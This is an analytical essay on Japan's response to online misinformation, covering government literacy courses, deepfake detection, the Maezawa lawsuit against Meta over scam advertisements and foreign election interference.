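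The Ministry justified the commercials with its 2025 survey, in which 87.8% of people said literacy was important but 75.3% took no particular steps to avoid spreading false information. Some of the 75.3% may share so little that they need no precautions. The figures are a weak argument for raising awareness among the rest, because most people already agree that literacy matters. Commercials would probably help more if they taught one specific habit.

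### Conformity and critical thinking

Sakamoto mainly criticises Japanese schools, which he argues favour conformity over critical thinking and leave people poorly prepared to question false information. He cites a 2018 OECD survey in which only 22.8% of Japanese teachers said they could help students think critically, compared with 85.9% in Britain and 61.1% in France. He also says that "information morality" (情報モラル), the part of moral education that covers online behaviour, relies on fear by stressing risks and discouraging internet use. He prefers "digital citizenship", which teaches people to take part in online life critically and responsibly.

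The OECD survey measured teachers' confidence, and Japanese teachers may simply be more modest about their abilities. Other OECD results in Mizuho's report are more favourable. Japanese 15-year-olds were more likely than the OECD average to have learned at school how to detect biased information, and they were about average at distinguishing fact from opinion. These results weaken the claim that Japanese schools neglect these skills altogether, though a lesson on bias does not necessarily encourage pupils to question their teachers.

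Sakamoto is milder about the Ministry's course, which he calls "minimum basic materials" for teaching adults in the community. His wider criticism still applies to parts of it. Learners mostly listen to a script, the test rewards approved answers, and the section on consequences relies on lawsuits and riots. Yamaguchi has also taught the checklist at an education ministry seminar for instructors in information morality, but he didn't discourage going online there. He told the instructors that using generative AI was becoming an essential skill. Mizuho's report also presents the course as one part of digital citizenship. The 120-minute version addresses the criticism best because it gives learners time to discuss what they have heard.

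### People who do not enrol

A specialist Mizuho interviewed pointed out that people who already care about the subject will look for a course, but getting everyone else to take one is difficult. The pilot could not test this because all its participants had agreed to attend a weekday evening lecture. Panel members also warned that young and middle-aged people stop listening once they feel they already know the subject.

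Mizuho's report suggests advertising the course in stations and on popular websites, and using lecturers people already trust, such as YouTubers or local television presenters. Another approach is to teach about false information in lessons people attend for other reasons. The Ministry's separate course for older people covers it alongside everyday digital problems, and its course for young people covers it alongside excessive phone use and criminal job offers.

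Workplaces may be the most promising way to reach adults, because employers can require staff to attend. The second edition's manual suggests adapting the course for companies and civil servants, with examples about damage to a firm's reputation and rumours after disasters. Workplace courses would still miss many retired people, whom schools don't reach either.

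## AI-generated fakes, scam advertisements and the limits of literacy

### Recognising fakes by eye

People are barely better than chance at recognising AI-generated media. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error that includes the 50% expected from guessing. They did slightly better with video (57%) than with still images (53%). In an online quiz by Microsoft's researchers, described in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), about 12,500 people judged images correctly 62% of the time.

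Image generators have improved since then, so people would probably do worse today. Participants in such tests also know that some items are fake, whereas someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't looking for fakes. But the tests leave out clues found in a feed, such as the account name, the caption and other people's replies.

In his January 2026 conversation with Dentsu's researchers, Yamaguchi mentioned a recent AI-made video about bears that had attracted wide attention in Japan. He wants to counter such fakes with tools that detect AI-made content, and he wants Japan to develop these tools itself.

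Warnings from an automatic detector are less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-made images and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. In a feed of 10,000 images, 2% of them AI-made, it will flag 190 fakes and 490 genuine images, so most of its warnings will be wrong. People would learn to ignore the warnings or to distrust real pictures. The detector would be far more useful on images that users have already reported. If half of those were fake, 95% of its warnings would be right.

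AI detectors also can't help with genuine material taken out of context. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms*, an essay about his book of that name, writes that clipped videos and fragments of information spread quickly around the 2024 elections and pushed facts and context into the background. In September 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in a speech to military commanders that the peace of yesterday does not guarantee peace from tomorrow. In November, a user of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, quoted only the second half, as though she were refusing to guarantee peace. The post had 13,000 likes by the next day. An AI detector would have found nothing wrong, because the words were hers, but anyone who looked up the speech on the prime minister's website would have found the first half.

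### What people can still learn about AI

Lessons on spotting deepfakes often teach visual flaws, such as hands with too many fingers. This knowledge goes out of date as generators improve, and it may do harm if people conclude that a picture without flaws is real. Asking where a picture came from remains useful for longer.

The Japan Fact-Check Center's newsletter *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* (2026) ("Scams spreading on social media: is self-defence the only option?") describes a ten-second video of President Trump swinging a bat in his office, posted on X two days after the American midterm elections of November 2026. It had more than 11.5 million views within days. Some viewers said it was obviously AI, while others took it as real and commented on how angry Trump looked. A viewer who couldn't tell by looking could still ask who had filmed it and why no news organisation was reporting that the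 president had wrecked his office. These questions would be easier to answer than whether AI made a picture, which learners are asked in the second edition of the government course.

People also need to know that AI systems can give wrong answers in fluent, confident language. In February 2026 the Japan Fact-Check Center published an article checking party leaders' statements in an election debate, and the article included a remark that does not appear in the video of the debate. The Center had used AI to pick out the points to check, and its staff had not fully verified the output. After an outsider raised the problem in June, the Center removed the remark and apologised. Its steering committee also found weaknesses in how the Center assessed primary sources and kept records, and in November the Center published a report and a plan to prevent similar errors.

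If professional fact-checkers can miss an invented quotation for four months, ordinary users will miss such quotations too. The remedy is the same as for a suspicious post: go back to the original, in this case the video. Yamaguchi calls it a positive trend that people are paying attention to verification by asking AI assistants to check social media posts, whether or not the answers amount to real fact-checking. This seems too generous, because a verdict from an assistant gives people a reason not to look for the source themselves.

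Labels on AI-made content could reduce the need for such checks, though they help only people who notice and understand them. Prominent labels are easier to notice, but people may then assume that anything without one is genuine. Similarly, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried warnings, participants considered the unmarked ones more accurate. People who make fakes to deceive have good reason to remove the label, so lessons should explain that unlabelled content may still be fake.

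### When searching makes things worse

Yamaguchi acknowledges research in which people who search more are more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* by Aslett and colleagues (2023), the best-known work of this kind, reports five experiments in the United States. In one of them, participants asked to search online before judging a false news article were about 19% more likely to rate it as true than those asked to judge it without searching.

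The cause seems to be what people find when they search. Aslett and colleagues recorded participants' searches and saw that some had copied the false article's headline or address into the search engine. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site among the top results, compared with 21% of searches worded differently. A false story often has distinctive phrases that reliable outlets never use, so a search for those phrases mainly finds other sites repeating the story. The reader then mistakes several copies of one claim for independent confirmation.

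This may help to explain why, in Yamaguchi's 2024 survey, following links to the source was associated with better judgement but searching for keywords was not. It also exposes a weakness in his suggestion that people check whether "others are saying the same thing", because a search for a false headline will often turn up others repeating it. Teachers could be more precise by telling people to describe the event in their own words and check whether the sites that confirm it have separate evidence.

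Searching still helps people who find a good fact-check, and what they find depends partly on the quality of the search engine. Search companies can therefore reduce the problem by improving their results, even if users learn nothing new.

### Scam advertisements and the Maezawa ruling

In impersonation scams, criminals buy social media advertisements that use a celebrity's name and face to promote fake investments. Yamaguchi says that many people trust these advertisements because a major platform carries them. Their mistake is understandable, because newspaper readers can reasonably expect a publisher to have some idea who is paying for an advertisement, and checking who published something is among the most common habits in Yamaguchi's survey.

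Yusaku Maezawa, the billionaire founder of a large online clothing retailer, is a frequent target. La Télé's *Un milliardaire japonais débouté dans sa plainte contre Meta pour fraude* (2026) quotes a typical advertisement in which he appears to say that he started with 10,000 yen and now earns 1.3 million yen in four days. In May 2024 he sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its Japanese subsidiary, asking for one yen in damages and an order to stop the advertisements. He wanted a ruling on whether Meta's conduct was legal, because a finding against the company would help victims claim compensation.

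The Tokyo District Court dismissed the case on 10 November 2026. *前澤友作さん、メタ社への1円訴訟で敗訴…フェイスブック詐欺広告のパブリシティ権侵害は認定*, from the Japanese legal news site 弁護士ドットコムニュース, reports that the judges agreed the advertisements infringed Maezawa's publicity right, which protects the commercial value of a famous person's name and image. But they did not hold Meta liable, because it had no direct part in posting the advertisements. The presiding judge said Meta "is merely a platform operator", according to Jiji Press in *Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads* (2026).

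The court said that it can be unlawful for a platform to leave an infringing post online, depending on the kind of infringement and how the victim has complained. Maezawa had sent Meta a notice before the advertisements appeared, but the notice did not identify their content or location. Meta did not search comprehensively for infringements when it reviewed advertisements, and the court found no evidence that the company had known about these advertisements straight away.

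This reasoning gives platforms little incentive to review advertisements more thoroughly, because a company that reviews them less is less likely to know about a particular fake. Nor can a celebrity specify an advertisement that does not exist yet. But a duty to catch every infringement could lead platforms to reject many lawful advertisements. A narrower duty to confirm who is paying for an advertisement would avoid much of that problem.

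The court also refused to order Meta to stop the advertisements, although it said there was a strong need to prevent them. It noted that Meta had taken down about a tenth of them within a day and almost all within two days. But if a criminal replaces each advertisement as it disappears, people can see the scam continuously even if each version is removed within two days. Maezawa made a similar objection the day after the ruling. In J-CAST ニュース's *前澤友作氏「2日以内に消せばいいではさすがに無理」 詐欺広告めぐるメタ訴訟、実損への賠償責任を主張* (2026), he argues that many people must see the advertisements and lose money within two days, and that platforms should bear some liability for the losses.

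The Tokyo ruling was the second defeat for such claims in a month. Tuoi Tre News' *Yokohama court dismisses suit against Meta over fake ads* (2026) reports that a Yokohama court had rejected another damages claim against Meta in October. XYZ's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta's advertising model* reports that the Court of Appeal in Warsaw, by contrast, sided with the businessman Rafał Brzoska and Omenaa Mensah over fraudulent advertisements that used their likenesses, and questioned Meta's defence that it only passively hosts what users post. Polish law does not bind Japanese judges, but the case shows that courts can see a company that sells advertising space as more than a passive host.

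Knowing about scams does not always protect people from them. 好書好日's *「70歳の法学者が、なぜロマンス詐欺に騙されたのか」書評 狙うのは「心」* (2026) reviews a memoir by Ryoichi Takakura, a retired law professor who had explained scam techniques to his students. A stranger calling herself Aiko contacted him on Facebook, using selfies that looked AI-made. He was suspicious at first, but lonely after retiring, and came to trust her. He lost nearly 10 million yen, even though a bank clerk suspected fraud and his brother tried to stop him. His case suggests that literacy teaching aimed at reasoning will do less for someone whose need for company is stronger than their doubts, though one case can't show how often education fails.

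### Who should carry the burden

Critics of literacy education object that it shifts responsibility from platforms to users. In *The Promises, Challenges, and Futures of Media Literacy* (2018), Monica Bulger and Patrick Davison warned that such programmes tend to focus on the individual's responsibility. After the Maezawa ruling, the Japan Fact-Check Center wrote that unless platforms strengthen their measures, people can reduce the harm only by defending themselves. The Center trains literacy instructors every month, but it objects that users are having to make up for what platforms do not do.

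The objection is strongest for advertisements. Meta takes the advertiser's payment and can demand proof of identity before anything appears, while a user sees only a familiar face and a promise of profit. Preventing the fraud at the point of sale should also cost less than teaching millions of people to recognise it. Literacy matters more for rumours spread in conversation, where the listener's judgement is the main protection.

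The criticism of blaming users largely does not apply to Yamaguchi, since he has always asked platforms to act as well. He wants them to be more open about their conduct in Japan, and he wants sites that carry false information to lose their advertising income. He also favours a system that scores the origin and reliability of information, and cites Community Notes, the notes that users attach to misleading posts on X, as a step in this direction. He took part in a Keio University project that proposes "ingredient labels" for information, modelled on food labels. These would show readers which field a piece of information comes from, what biases it has and which perspectives are missing.

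These proposals would make checking easier, but readers would still have to do it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a bias, which is much harder than measuring the salt in food. None of the proposals would compensate people who had lost money to a scam advertisement. Yamaguchi fears that governments could use laws against false information to target their critics. That is a serious reason for caution about regulating political speech, but it is a much weaker objection to regulating paid advertisements, because the state can require platforms to verify advertisers without deciding which opinions are true.

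Google also sells advertising, and its Japanese arm funds Innovation Nippon. Yamaguchi has had links with other internet companies too, and his seminar slides from November 2023 list advisory roles at the games company Gree and the online marketplace Mercari.

The funding does not show that the survey results are wrong. Some are awkward for any company that would like to rely on users to spot false information, especially the finding that people with higher literacy scores were no better at recognising false claims. Funding is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask. Innovation Nippon's surveys describe in detail what users know and do, but questionnaires can't measure how much false information recommendation systems promote. Researchers would need platform data for that, which is a good argument for the transparency Yamaguchi requests.

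### Foreign influence on elections

Foreign governments can combine fake accounts, AI-written posts and genuine news in a single campaign, and an ordinary voter is unlikely to see all of it. During the campaign for Japan's upper-house election of July 2025, the researcher Ichiro Yamamoto reported that Russian bots were spreading disinformation. Maiko Ichihara, a specialist in international affairs, writes in *Japan's Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI* that the next day X froze the five accounts he had named. She also warns that Russian operations are flooding AI systems with propaganda. If so, a voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious post could get the same propaganda back.

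The frozen accounts are evidence of an attempt to influence voters, but not that it changed anyone's vote. A platform can also freeze an account for automated posting without establishing who runs it. In his July 2026 article for Toyo Keizai, Yamaguchi treats the 2025 election as the point when foreign interference became a realistic prospect for Japan, and discusses how AI and bots might shape public opinion.

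Other researchers doubt that correcting falsehoods is the right place to start. Ichida (2024), in *Challenges in Measures against Digital Influence Operations*, argues that China, Russia and Iran mainly want to widen divisions and distrust that already exist in other countries. False information on large platforms is only one of their methods, so measures that concentrate on it have limited effect. This is a problem for literacy education as well as fact-checking, because an accurate story about a real crime can widen these divisions and would pass a checklist. Lessons that make people suspicious of all news could even help such a campaign, which is another reason to measure whether teaching reduces trust in accurate reports.

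Kengo Ushiwaka of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies makes a related criticism in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性* ("Corrective narratives and government credibility in cognitive warfare", 2026). He writes that Japan still leans towards checking facts after falsehoods have spread. He sees a May 2026 law creating a national intelligence council and a new intelligence bureau as a step forward. In September Takaichi held the first meeting of an expert panel on intelligence. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the government was considering criminal penalties for foreign spying and planned new measures against interference in elections.

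Japan has also begun to set rules for platforms. In June 2026 parliament amended the election law and related legislation to limit the spread of fake videos and abuse during campaigns. The amendments largely leave action to the companies and contain essentially no penalties. Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor who sits on a Ministry study group, told J-CAST that election boards, police and platforms need a framework for working together. In October the Ministry published draft guidelines for large platforms. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the recommended measures include stopping payments for harmful election content and putting warnings on AI-made images. Stopping payments is close to what Yamaguchi has long asked for. It removes one of the motives for making fakes, so it works even if voters never learn to recognise them.

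Regulating false information calls for the most caution during elections, because the ministers who would enforce the law are often candidates themselves. The communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, told Toyo Keizai in September 2026 that the government cannot step in and declare something misinformation. Yamaguchi's caution about regulation implies the same position. Rules about payments, automated accounts and the identity of advertisers are less risky, because officials can apply them without deciding whether a political claim is true.

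Laws against foreign interference also depend on deciding who counts as a hostile power. Ichida described a dispute over this in an October 2026 column for Newsweek Japan. The US State Department had objected to an international disinformation conference's plan to discuss the United States as a source of information manipulation, and several government bodies withdrew their support. He asks whether countries can judge interference by an ally by the same standard as interference by an adversary. Japan could reduce this problem by defining the prohibited conduct, such as secretly paying people to post about an election, and applying the rule to every foreign government.
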